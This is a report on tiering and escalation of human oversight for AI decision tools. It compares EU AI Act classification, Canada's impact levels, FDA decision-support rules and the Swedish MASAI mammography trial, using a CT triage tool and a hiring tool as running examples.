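The simplest way to combine these quantities is to multiply the number of decisions by the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of wrong outputs that people act on, and the average harm. The product is useful for comparing two versions of one tool, but it is a poor guide to tiers because one death and several thousand small losses can give the same result. A tiering scheme therefore needs a rule for which quantity takes priority.

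### Lists of uses

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk if a law listed in Annex I covers it as a product, or as a safety component of a product, and requires an outside body to assess the product. A system can also qualify if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

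The CT tool falls under the product route because EU law requires an outside assessment of most software that informs diagnosis. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the political agreement of May 2026 kept such devices in the high-risk class. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only reduces the scanner's electricity use would probably benefit, but the CT tool is itself a medical device.

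The hiring tool falls under Annex III. How much of that list really is high-risk depends on an exemption in Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets narrowly. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), there is no formal timetable for its adoption, and even the final version will not be binding. A provider can claim the exemption for a system that does one of four things:

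- **It performs a narrow procedural task**, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes too far.
- **It improves finished human work**, for example by flagging contradictions in it. Proposing a substantially different result does not count.
- **It detects departures from earlier decision patterns**, for instance in completed benefit checks, provided that a person properly reviews any discrepancy before changing a decision.
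- **It prepares for an assessment**, for example by finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim.

The provider makes this judgment itself, and must document it and register the system. It cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work.

The hiring tool fails on both counts, because it scores applicants and profiles them. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that the draft allows the exemption for CV parsers and interview scheduling but treats scoring applicants' answers as high-risk. The tool's transcription module only turns speech into text, so on its own it might pass as a narrow procedural task. However, the European Commission would treat modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. Otherwise a provider could split off the module that makes the errors for second-language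 speakers and claim the exemption for it.

If a provider markets a chatbot as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude hiring, the European Commission would generally count hiring among the chatbot's intended purposes. An employer that builds its own CV-sifting agent on such a chatbot can take on the provider's duties.

A list of high-risk uses is predictable, and a provider can check it before writing any code. But it doesn't account for how well a particular system performs, so a hiring tool that misjudges one applicant in 100 is in the same tier as one that misjudges ten in 100. Its drafters may also leave out uses that carry severe risks. For example, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it assigns no tier to a military targeting system.

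### Questionnaires with levels

Canada's federal government assesses systems individually. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use, whether the system assists a decision-maker or replaces one. Its questions cover the data, the kind of decision, the people affected, and how long the effects last. The answers earn points, and the total determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

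Level I covers minor, brief and reversible effects on people's rights, health or economic interests. Level II covers moderate, short-term effects that are likely to be reversible, Level III covers serious effects that are hard to reverse, and Level IV covers very serious, irreversible ones. A system at Level I or II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

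Each level covers about a quarter of the possible score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation can deduct 15% from its raw score. Some of those points are for letting staff override the system and for logging the overrides. A system with a raw score of 58% of the maximum would be in Level III, but the deduction would take it below 50%, into Level II. A department's promise to let staff override the system may therefore help remove the requirement that a person make the decision.

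### Matrices of consequence and influence

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, determine risk by combining ratings on two scales. *Decision consequence* combines the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error in time. *Model influence* is the weight the model's output carries compared with other evidence.

| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
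|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Medium | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| High | Medium | Medium-high | High |

The framework then matches risk to three ordered levels of oversight, named with the 2019 European expert group's terms. At high risk, a human in command keeps control of the decision and can pause the system. At medium and medium-high risk, a human in the loop approves each output before anyone acts on it. From low to medium risk, a human on the loop supervises a system that otherwise runs by itself. Medium risk falls under both of the last two arrangements, so an organisation with a medium-risk tool could choose to check every output or only anomalies.

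The scales are also easy to mix up. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate software that books patients' appointments as medium on influence because it makes no safety-critical decisions. That is a reason for a low *consequence* rating, which they also give it. Its influence is surely high, since it books most appointments on its own. Correcting the influence rating would raise the software's overall rating from low-medium to medium, where the framework is ambiguous.

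The framework's loan example is harder to fix. A model that recommends approving or refusing loans rates high on both scales, so the framework requires a loan officer to make the final decision. If the officer does, the model's influence drops to medium and the risk to medium-high, a tier that requires only that someone approve the model's output. A standard could avoid this circularity by defining influence as the model's influence before any oversight.

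Assessors can at least measure influence once a system is in use. The Polish job centres' tool was formally advisory and might have been rated as having medium influence, but clerks rarely overrode it, which suggests its influence was high. Clerks would also rarely override a very accurate tool, so an assessor would also need to know how often they should have disagreed.

Medical-device regulators have used a similar matrix since 2014. It comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, refers developers to it for risk categories. Software for a critical condition is in category IV, the highest, if its output is used to diagnose or treat, category III if it drives the next step in care, and category II if it only informs the clinician. The corresponding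 categories are III, II and I for a serious condition, and II, I and I for a non-serious one. The CT tool would be in category III as an aid to a radiologist, and in category IV if doctors treated its output as the diagnosis.

### Composite scores

A single number promises finer distinctions than a few tiers. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, rate the likelihood (L) and impact (I) of a type of failure from 0 to 5 and convert them into a severity between 0 and 1:

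U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I)

A higher value of the constant k represents a lower organisational tolerance for risk. The formula is useful only if the product L·I is rescaled, because on the raw scales with k = 4, a failure rated 1 for both likelihood and impact already scores 0.98. Dividing the product by 25 fixes this, but the score still separates the worst risks least, because a rise in the rescaled product from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.25 to the score, while a rise from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.02.

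CORTEX then combines this severity with five weighted modifiers, for context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and residual risk. In a weighted sum, the parts compensate for each other at a fixed rate, so better logging, for example, can offset a given increase in the chance of death. Setting that rate is a moral judgment, not a technical one, and someone has to defend it. The parts also overlap, because a system's high-risk status under the AI Act raises its governance modifier even though that status already reflects the severity of possible harm.

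The likelihood ratings are based on the number of incidents in a public database and don't account for how often people used the systems. Muhammad and colleagues list 66 incidents of toxic or misleading output but only two of excessive trust caused by an interface. Yet experiments have found excessive trust in many participants. Excessive trust seldom makes the news, so ratings based on reported incidents will understate it.

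### Does a human reviewer lower the tier?

According to a European Commission draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. A provider therefore cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve its results. The EU AI Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so if promising a reviewer removed the system from that class, it would also remove the duty to make the reviewer effective.

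Another reason for this position is that the provider has to classify the system before selling it, and at that point cannot know whether a hospital will give radiologists two minutes per scan or 30 seconds.

Human work affects the exemption in Article 6(3) mainly through whether it comes before or after the software's. If a manager draws up a shortlist unaided and then runs software that looks for departures from the company's past decisions, the software could be exempt, provided it does not profile the applicants or the manager. If the software evaluates each applicant first, it does more than prepare the manager's decision, even if the manager is free to disagree.

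US law on medical software gives the reviewer more weight. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA regulation of devices. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
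- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it.

The argument for the exclusion is that a doctor who has time to follow the software's reasoning, and can follow it, still makes the decision, much as if she had consulted a textbook. Regulating such software like a scanner would delay useful tools and add little safety. But the presence of a doctor is not enough, so the FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, method, data and validation studies in plain language, and tell the user which patient information is missing.

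One of the FDA's examples is software, developed on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Although a professional uses it without time pressure, the FDA considers it a device because the developer does not adequately disclose which patient information the software uses, how the data were distributed, or which variables mattered most for the recommendation.

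Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the FDA's criterion of independent review, since the professional is unlikely to have time for one. The agency also reasons that urgency increases automation bias. It would not enforce device rules against certain software that predicts heart disease from ordinary records, but it would if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance's examples leave a wide gap between the 24-hour prediction and a forecast of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, which it treats as suitable for planning.

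The two regulators agree that a reviewer's signature proves little. They disagree about whether a well-explained recommendation on a particular case should face lighter regulation. In the United States, software that ranks treatments for a patient and shows the underlying studies can fall outside device regulation. By the Commission's reasoning, a system that recommends granting or refusing a particular benefits claim stays high-risk however good its explanation is. The two rules do not apply to the same products, since the exemption in Article 6(3) is not available to medical devices, but a common standard would have to choose between the two approaches.

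The experiments favour the Commission's approach. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had training in AI and an average of more than 12 minutes per case, yet flawed advice still misled many of them. Explanations often failed to help people reject bad advice. The FDA's exclusion depends on what the software lets a professional review, whether or not anyone reviews it. The agency notes only that developers may need usability tests "in some cases". However, its limits on images and urgent decisions keep many of the most dangerous tools regulated.

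The drawback of the Commission's approach is that careful design does not lead to lighter requirements. If a tool makes 20 errors, an overseer who catches 80% of them misses four, while one who does no better than the inexperienced mammogram readers misses about 16. Ignoring this difference seems wasteful, but a tier based only on whether an overseer is present ignores it too. A standard could set the tier as though nobody reviewed the output, then allow lighter checks where tests show that errors rarely get through. The provider of a well-supervised tool would still have to pay for the tests.

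### The two tools under three schemes

The Canadian directive binds only federal institutions, so its levels here are estimates based on its descriptions of harm rather than results of the questionnaire. The matrix ratings are also judgments that another assessor could dispute.

| Scheme | Head-CT tool | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk, as a medical device | High-risk, as a listed use in employment |
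| Canadian directive | Level IV: possible death, irreversible | Level II, or III if the harm lasts |
| Consequence and influence | Medium-high: high consequence, medium influence | Medium-high: medium consequence, high influence |

The AI Act places both tools in the same class and requires providers and deployers to arrange oversight in proportion to the risk. The class does not determine whether a person must look at every output, so a hospital and an employer would still have to work out how much oversight is proportionate in their own settings.

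In Canada, a radiologist would have to make every final diagnosis. The hiring tool's level depends on how the assessor counts the harm. An applicant who loses one interview can apply elsewhere, which suggests Level II, where the tool could send invitations without a manager. But if many employers use the tool, the same garbled transcripts could keep someone out of work for a year. That would be closer to Level III, where a person must decide. Neither the employer nor the applicant can see this cumulative harm from a single decision, so the assessor would need to know how widely the provider sells the tool.

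Under the matrix, both tools need a person to approve each output before anyone acts on it. They reach the same tier for opposite reasons, so the main task for the CT tool is to catch rare errors with terrible results, while for the hiring tool it is to make the manager consider evidence other than the score. The ratings can also change with the setting. At night, a junior doctor might rely on the CT tool because no radiologist is available. Its influence and risk then both become high, and the framework requires someone with the authority to pause it, so the hospital would have to staff that role at night.

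Reporting only the final tier would lose this information, so a standard should require the assessor to record the quantities separately, along with the setting they apply to.

### Tiers for systems and tiers for cases

All three schemes rate a system or a use, but cases within one use differ in how much attention they need. For example, a clear recording from a strong applicant needs less than a garbled one. An organisation can score each case and set the level of review by that score, so that scarce attention goes where it is most useful.

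Risk ratings often rely on the output that the overseer is supposed to check, which is a weakness. In the sample hospital used for the CT screen, the tool left 850 of 1,000 scans unflagged, and three of those patients had a bleed. If unflagged scans went into a low tier that nobody reviewed, the hospital would miss those three, 6% of all its patients with bleeds. Ratings are safer when they are based on signs that don't depend on the tool's conclusion, such as poor audio, a patient who moved, or symptoms that don't fit the result.

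Rating cases one at a time also misses harm that is visible only across a group. For example, second-language applicants may each lose a few points, but too few to move any single application into a higher risk tier.

The FDA works at an intermediate level and classifies each *function* of a product. One program can contain an unregulated function that lists treatment guidelines and a regulated one that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. This approach would suit a tool like AI Consult in Kenya, whose advice ranges from routine tests to oxygen for an infant. A common standard could use the function's tier to set the minimum level of review, and let features of the individual case raise that level but never lower it. A hospital could then send a blurred scan to a second radiologist, but could not skip the first radiologist's reading just because the tool reported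 high confidence.

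## Oversight patterns and escalation

A risk tier determines how much review a system needs, and an oversight pattern determines how people carry out that review in ordinary cases. Escalation rules cover the cases and problems that the first reviewer should not handle alone. Staffing oversight patterns and escalation rules is harder than writing them, so a standard that required a pattern without considering the workload might achieve little.

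### The common patterns

Most arrangements combine a few basic patterns. Three have familiar labels from the 2019 European expert group, but the definitions below are narrower than the group's.

| Pattern | What a person reviews | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output ("in the loop") | Every output | Before anyone acts on it | Accept, change or reject it |
| Monitoring ("on the loop") | The system's operation, and any alerts | While the system runs | Interrupt, correct or stop it |
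| Control of use ("in command") | Overall performance and effects | Before deployment and at intervals | Decide whether, where and how to use the system |
| Sampling | A random or chosen share of outputs | Usually afterwards | Correct those cases and report patterns |
| Double review | Some or all outputs, by two people | Before anyone acts | Depends on how the two judgments combine |

A hospital could combine several of these oversight patterns for its CT tool. For example, a radiologist could approve each result and a senior colleague could check a monthly sample.

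Sampling catches common faults but often misses rare ones. In the sample hospital, 3 of the 850 scans that the tool left unflagged showed a bleed. A 5% random sample of those scans has about a 14% chance of including any of the three. If the hiring tool garbled one recording in ten, a sample of 43 recordings would almost certainly include a garbled one.

A standard that requires two reviewers leaves open which kind of error becomes rarer unless it also specifies whether one or both must accept an output before anyone acts on it. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must accept, only 4% of wrong outputs get through, but 19% of right ones are blocked. If one acceptance is enough, only 1% of right outputs are blocked, but 36% of wrong ones get through.

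### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal. Requiring agreement suits a use in which the main danger is stopping or arresting the wrong person, but it also lets one mistaken reviewer block a correct match.

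The preamble, which Mishcon de Reya quotes, allows the two people to come from the same or different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and authorities are most likely to use such systems in these fields.

The Act does not define "separately". If the second officer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match and follows that decision, the pair accepts 20% of wrong matches instead of 4%. Hiding the first officer's conclusion would help, but the same high match score may still influence both officers, or both may find the same two faces hard to tell apart, so the true figure would probably be between 4% and 20%. A standard could require the second officer to compare the images before seeing the score or the first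 officer's answer.

### What the labels leave open

For Kandikatla and Radeljić, a human in the loop approves each output. Jerry and colleagues use the same term for reviewers who see only the outputs that automated checks flag, for example because the text is too hard to read or a safety warning is missing. Other outputs can go out unread. A provider could truthfully say that a product using either arrangement has a "human in the loop".

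The term "on the loop" is no clearer. In debates about autonomous weapons, it usually means that someone watches the weapon and can stop it in time. In the system Jerry and colleagues describe, supervisors on the loop look at trends, such as the share of outputs that need review, and adjust the thresholds. They would notice the system getting worse but would not stop a particular wrong instruction.

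Gaube and colleagues make these differences easier to see by separating three layers: correcting single outputs, repairing the system, and enforcing rules. Their hiring example assigns the work as follows.

| Layer | Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription errors, audio quality, accents | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
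| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks and differences between groups of applicants | Warn the others; stop the scoring module |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness problems | Warn the others; stop the module; suggest remedies |

An employer that reported only a "human in the loop" might have filled only the first of the three rows. A standard should therefore require organisations to describe the oversight pattern they use at each layer. At the systemic layer, for instance, a technician could sample old decisions or receive alerts from a dashboard.

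### A template for documenting oversight

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for such a description. It begins with the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. It then covers the task, technology, people and organisation involved in the oversight itself, and finally how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. An organisation completes the oversight parts for each layer that applies to it.

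Teams of the paper's own authors tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These trials show that experts can complete the template, but not that it improves oversight. In the hiring case, the template did expose the risk of diffused responsibility.

The completed hiring template shows how that could happen. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring module, and the instructions let each overseer decide when to act, based on their training, duties and discretion. Each layer also reports problems to the others. Suppose the technician reports that scores for second-language speakers have fallen. The compliance officer might wait for a technical explanation while the technician waits for a ruling on fairness and the hiring manager assumes that one of them will act. The tool would then keep marking these speakers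 down even though all three had followed the template.

Describing everyone's role in more detail would not necessarily fix this. The template has a place for decision protocols but does not require the organisation to name one person who must decide by a certain time. A standard could add that requirement and still let several people stop the system in an emergency.

### The Swedish mammography trial

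The best test of an escalation rule so far is Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial, which used an AI score to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI.

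The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to reveal these marks only after a first look. If an examination was in roughly the top 1% of risk, the radiologists were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could also refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

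As a further safeguard, the trial allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging to read alone (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*). The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, which was normal practice in the region, so the two readings were not independent.

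The rule sent 3,800 examinations, or 7.2%, to two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on workload and detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

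| Result | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, while the cancer detection rate rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9 to 51). False alarms hardly changed. The radiologists also used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the system's highest-risk group despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

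The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it raised the rate by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed. The difference was 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a reduction that AI achieved. The trial shows that the procedure is unlikely to be much worse on this measure and that it finds more cancers at screening.

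Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Over follow-up, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although randomisation should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance, and some are probably cancers that would have appeared later. Others might never have harmed the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring, but later screening rounds will provide better evidence.

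The trial tested the score, the marks and the change in staffing together. The marks may have produced most of the extra detection. If so, a hospital that copied only the staffing rule could save time but miss more cancers. The results also come from one country, one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result and the AI acted as an independent third reader. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. Radiologists were "in the loop" in both studies, but the AI was an extra reader for every case in ScreenTrustCAD, whereas in MASAI it reduced the number of readers for most cases.

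An update can also change which cases are escalated, even if no one rewrites the escalation rule. On Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 93.5% for a newer version. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. A rule based on that score would therefore send more than half of these hard cases to a single reader, which is a good reason to keep that reader.

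### The parts of an escalation rule

A complete escalation rule has six parts. "Refer difficult cases to a senior colleague" is unusable as a rule because it leaves almost every decision to the person who is already unsure. The table shows the six parts for MASAI and for a garbled recording in the hiring tool, where the figures are illustrative.

| Part | MASAI | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk score of 10, or a reader's own doubt | More than 15% of words transcribed wrongly, or an applicant's complaint |
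| Recipient | A second radiologist, or a meeting of two | A named recruiter, with a named deputy |
| Time limit | None reported | Two working days, and before invitations go out |
| Authority | Decide whether to recall the woman | Discard the score and invite the applicant |
| Fallback | Two readers if the AI gives no score | Invitations wait until someone has watched the recording |
| Record | Readings, recalls and later diagnoses | Trigger, times, decision and reason |

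The time limit for an escalated case should depend on how quickly harm follows. Two days may be acceptable for a job application, but a suspected bleed in the brain needs an answer within minutes. The recipient also needs an advantage over the first reviewer, such as more expertise, information or time, or the case will be no easier to decide.

The fallback determines what happens if the recipient doesn't answer. Jerry and colleagues' system holds back risky medication instructions, which protects the patient from a wrong dose, but if the reviewer has gone home, the patient may leave with no instructions. In that case, a pharmacist could explain the medicine in person. In MASAI, software failures triggered the fallback 342 times, and the women affected received ordinary double reading.

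The record should link each review's trigger to its outcome. The design by Jerry and colleagues records which signal caused the review and which kind of expert had to resolve it. Adding the outcomes lets an organisation see which triggers find errors and which mainly waste time.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can set the trigger. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the cost of the error, r the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the organisation pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. The review is cheaper if

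c + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × r > c

Suppose an employer values the harm from a wrongly rejected application at €5,000, including the harm to the applicant. A second recruiter corrects 80% of errors, and each review costs €40. The employer should then escalate any application where the chance that the score leads to a wrongful rejection is more than 40 ÷ (5,000 × 0.8), or 1%.

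The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct result to a wrong one. If they do so in 1% of cases, at the same cost of €5,000, the expected cost of each review rises by nearly €50 and the threshold rises to about 2.2%. Escalating a case to a careless reviewer can therefore be worse than not escalating it.

The employer should estimate p from signs such as audio quality, not from the tool's own confidence score, and has to check how often those signs lead to wrong scores.

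Choosing L involves a moral judgment. If the employer based it on salary, applicants for low-paid jobs would receive fewer reviews, although missing out on the job might hurt them more. The formula is therefore best used to decide which cases get additional review, above the minimum for the system's risk tier.

### When too many cases qualify

Now suppose that 120 applications a day pass the 1% threshold, but the recruiters can review only 50 properly. If they take cases in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 70 a day. After a five-day week, 350 cases are waiting, and a new one will take seven working days to reach a recruiter, which exceeds the two-day limit in the escalation rule.

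How many errors the recruiters correct depends on how they respond. Suppose the 120 cases contain 4.8 errors on average, 3.4 of them in the 50 riskiest cases and 1.4 in the other 70. Suppose also that recruiters who rush through all 120 cases correct only 30% of the errors.

| Response | Errors corrected per day |
|---|---|
| Rush through all 120 | 1.4 |
| Review 50 regardless of risk | 1.6 |
| Review the 50 riskiest properly | 2.7 |
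| Add staff and review all 120 properly | 3.8 |

With the existing staff, the employer should rank the cases and raise the threshold. If the 50th case has a 3% chance of error, 3% becomes the working threshold. But by the employer's own figures, reviewing the other 70 cases would cost €2,800 a day and prevent an average of €5,600 in harm, so the employer should hire more recruiters.

Making reviews faster and cheaper has a limited benefit because more cases then qualify for review. If a better screen halved the time and cost of a review, the recruiters could handle 100 cases a day, but the threshold would fall to 0.5% and more than 120 cases would qualify. Removing the cause may be more effective, for example by asking applicants to record again as soon as the software detects poor audio.

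If the employer can do none of this, it should use the tool for fewer applications. It should not let the unreviewed scores stand by default, because the staff shortage would then harm the applicants with doubtful scores. A standard could require organisations to compare the expected number of escalations with the number staff can handle, and to stop relying on the affected outputs once the backlog exceeds the time limit.

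### Models that defer to people

Research on *learning to defer* uses a similar calculation but lets r vary from case to case. A basic system passes a case to a person when its own confidence is low. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained models that also accounted for how accurate or biased the person was likely to be. If a recording is so garbled that a recruiter can't understand it either, sending it to her doesn't help, however likely the score is to be wrong.

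*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes a system that learned from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to defer to clinicians. In a simulation using British breast-screening records, it would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the simulation used past readings, it assumed that clinicians would perform as before on the cases they received.

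That assumption can fail. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge wildlife photographs that an AI system had deferred to them. People were more accurate when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. An escalation screen might therefore mark a score as unreliable without showing the score to the recruiter.

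Much of this research also leaves out staffing limits, so a model might pass 200 cases to the best radiologist on Monday and ten on Tuesday. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) includes a limit on each person's caseload, which any practical scheme would need.

### Alert fatigue

A sensible threshold can still produce mostly false alarms. In the hiring example, 120 escalations contain fewer than five errors, so a recruiter finds nothing wrong in about 24 of every 25 cases. People who rarely find an error get worse at spotting one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

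Hospitals have long dealt with doctors overriding drug-safety alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides were justified because the alert did not matter for that patient. The danger is that doctors start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

Ancker and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to study what makes clinicians less likely to accept reminders. The likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a visit, and it also fell when more of the reminders were repeats. Clinicians' overall workload had no clear effect, which suggests that repetitive and uninformative alerts reduced acceptance more than workload did. However, the study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ in other ways that affect acceptance.

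This means that r in the escalation formula depends partly on the threshold. If a large number of cases reduces r from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 2%, and some of those cases no longer justify a review. An organisation should therefore measure r at the actual volume of cases instead of taking it from a short trial with few alerts. Grouping repeated alerts may also help. If one faulty microphone garbles 30 recordings, a recruiter needs a single alert about the microphone rather than 30 about applicants.

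### From a single case to suspension

A reviewer who corrects the same error every day protects each applicant or patient but leaves the fault in place. At some point, the problem should go to people who can restrict or repair the system. In the diagnostic example by Gaube and colleagues, a safety officer reviews patterns of errors, and a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, which is a milder step than suspending it.

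Alsayed (2026) argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that many organisations stop at dashboards and reports, without deciding in advance what should follow a bad result. The proposed framework links measurements to decisions about whether a system may stay in use. The principle is sound, although the framework's composite scores would need testing in real organisations. Differences between groups can also trigger these decisions, but fairness monitoring has to define those differences.

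Suppose the hospital expects the CT tool to miss 3 bleeds in every 850 unflagged scans, and suspends the tool whenever it finds 8 or more. If the true rate is still 3, chance alone would produce 8 or more misses in only about 1% of batches. But if the true rate had doubled to 6, only about a quarter of batches would reach 8, and the hospital could keep using a dangerous tool for months. Suspending the tool at 6 or more misses would detect the doubling in 55% of batches, but would cause false alarms in 8% of batches when the rate hadn't changed.

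The hospital could use both limits. At six misses, it would start an investigation and temporarily send all unflagged scans to a second radiologist, and at eight it would suspend the tool. It should suspend the tool immediately after a single death with an obvious technical cause, such as the software attaching results to the wrong patient.

MASAI also had a lower limit for cancer detection. After the first 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked whether AI-supported screening found more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 under double reading, and the trial continued. The limit was lenient, since a procedure that missed a third of the cancers found by double reading would still have passed. A hospital with an established service should set a limit much closer to its normal performance.

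The power to suspend a system is useful only if the organisation can work without that system. In MASAI, ordinary double reading took 79% more readings than the AI-supported procedure. A screening service that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload could not switch the AI off for long without delaying women's results, so its manager would have a strong reason never to do so. Standards should require deployers to keep a workable fallback with enough trained people, and to practise using it.

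### Serious-incident reports

The AI Act makes some escalation compulsory. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately.

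Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts if the system caused it "directly or indirectly" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). This wording matters for decision support because a provider could otherwise argue that the person who made the final decision caused the harm.

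Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from 2 to 15 days, according to Jones Walker (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm. These are the maximum times for reporting to a regulator, and they are far too slow for protecting the next patient. The provider may send an incomplete report first, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, but must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before informing the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A hospital can switch the CT tool off at once, but the provider should not replace the model without first telling the authorities.

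The two running examples fall under different reporting rules. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so a death after a missed bleed would be reported under medical-device law. The hiring tool is fully subject to Article 73. One garbled interview would probably not have to be reported, but systematic discrimination against second-language speakers could.

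The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duty to report began on 2 August 2026, well before the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 take effect. Between those dates, providers will depend largely on contracts and goodwill to learn what happens at their customers' sites.

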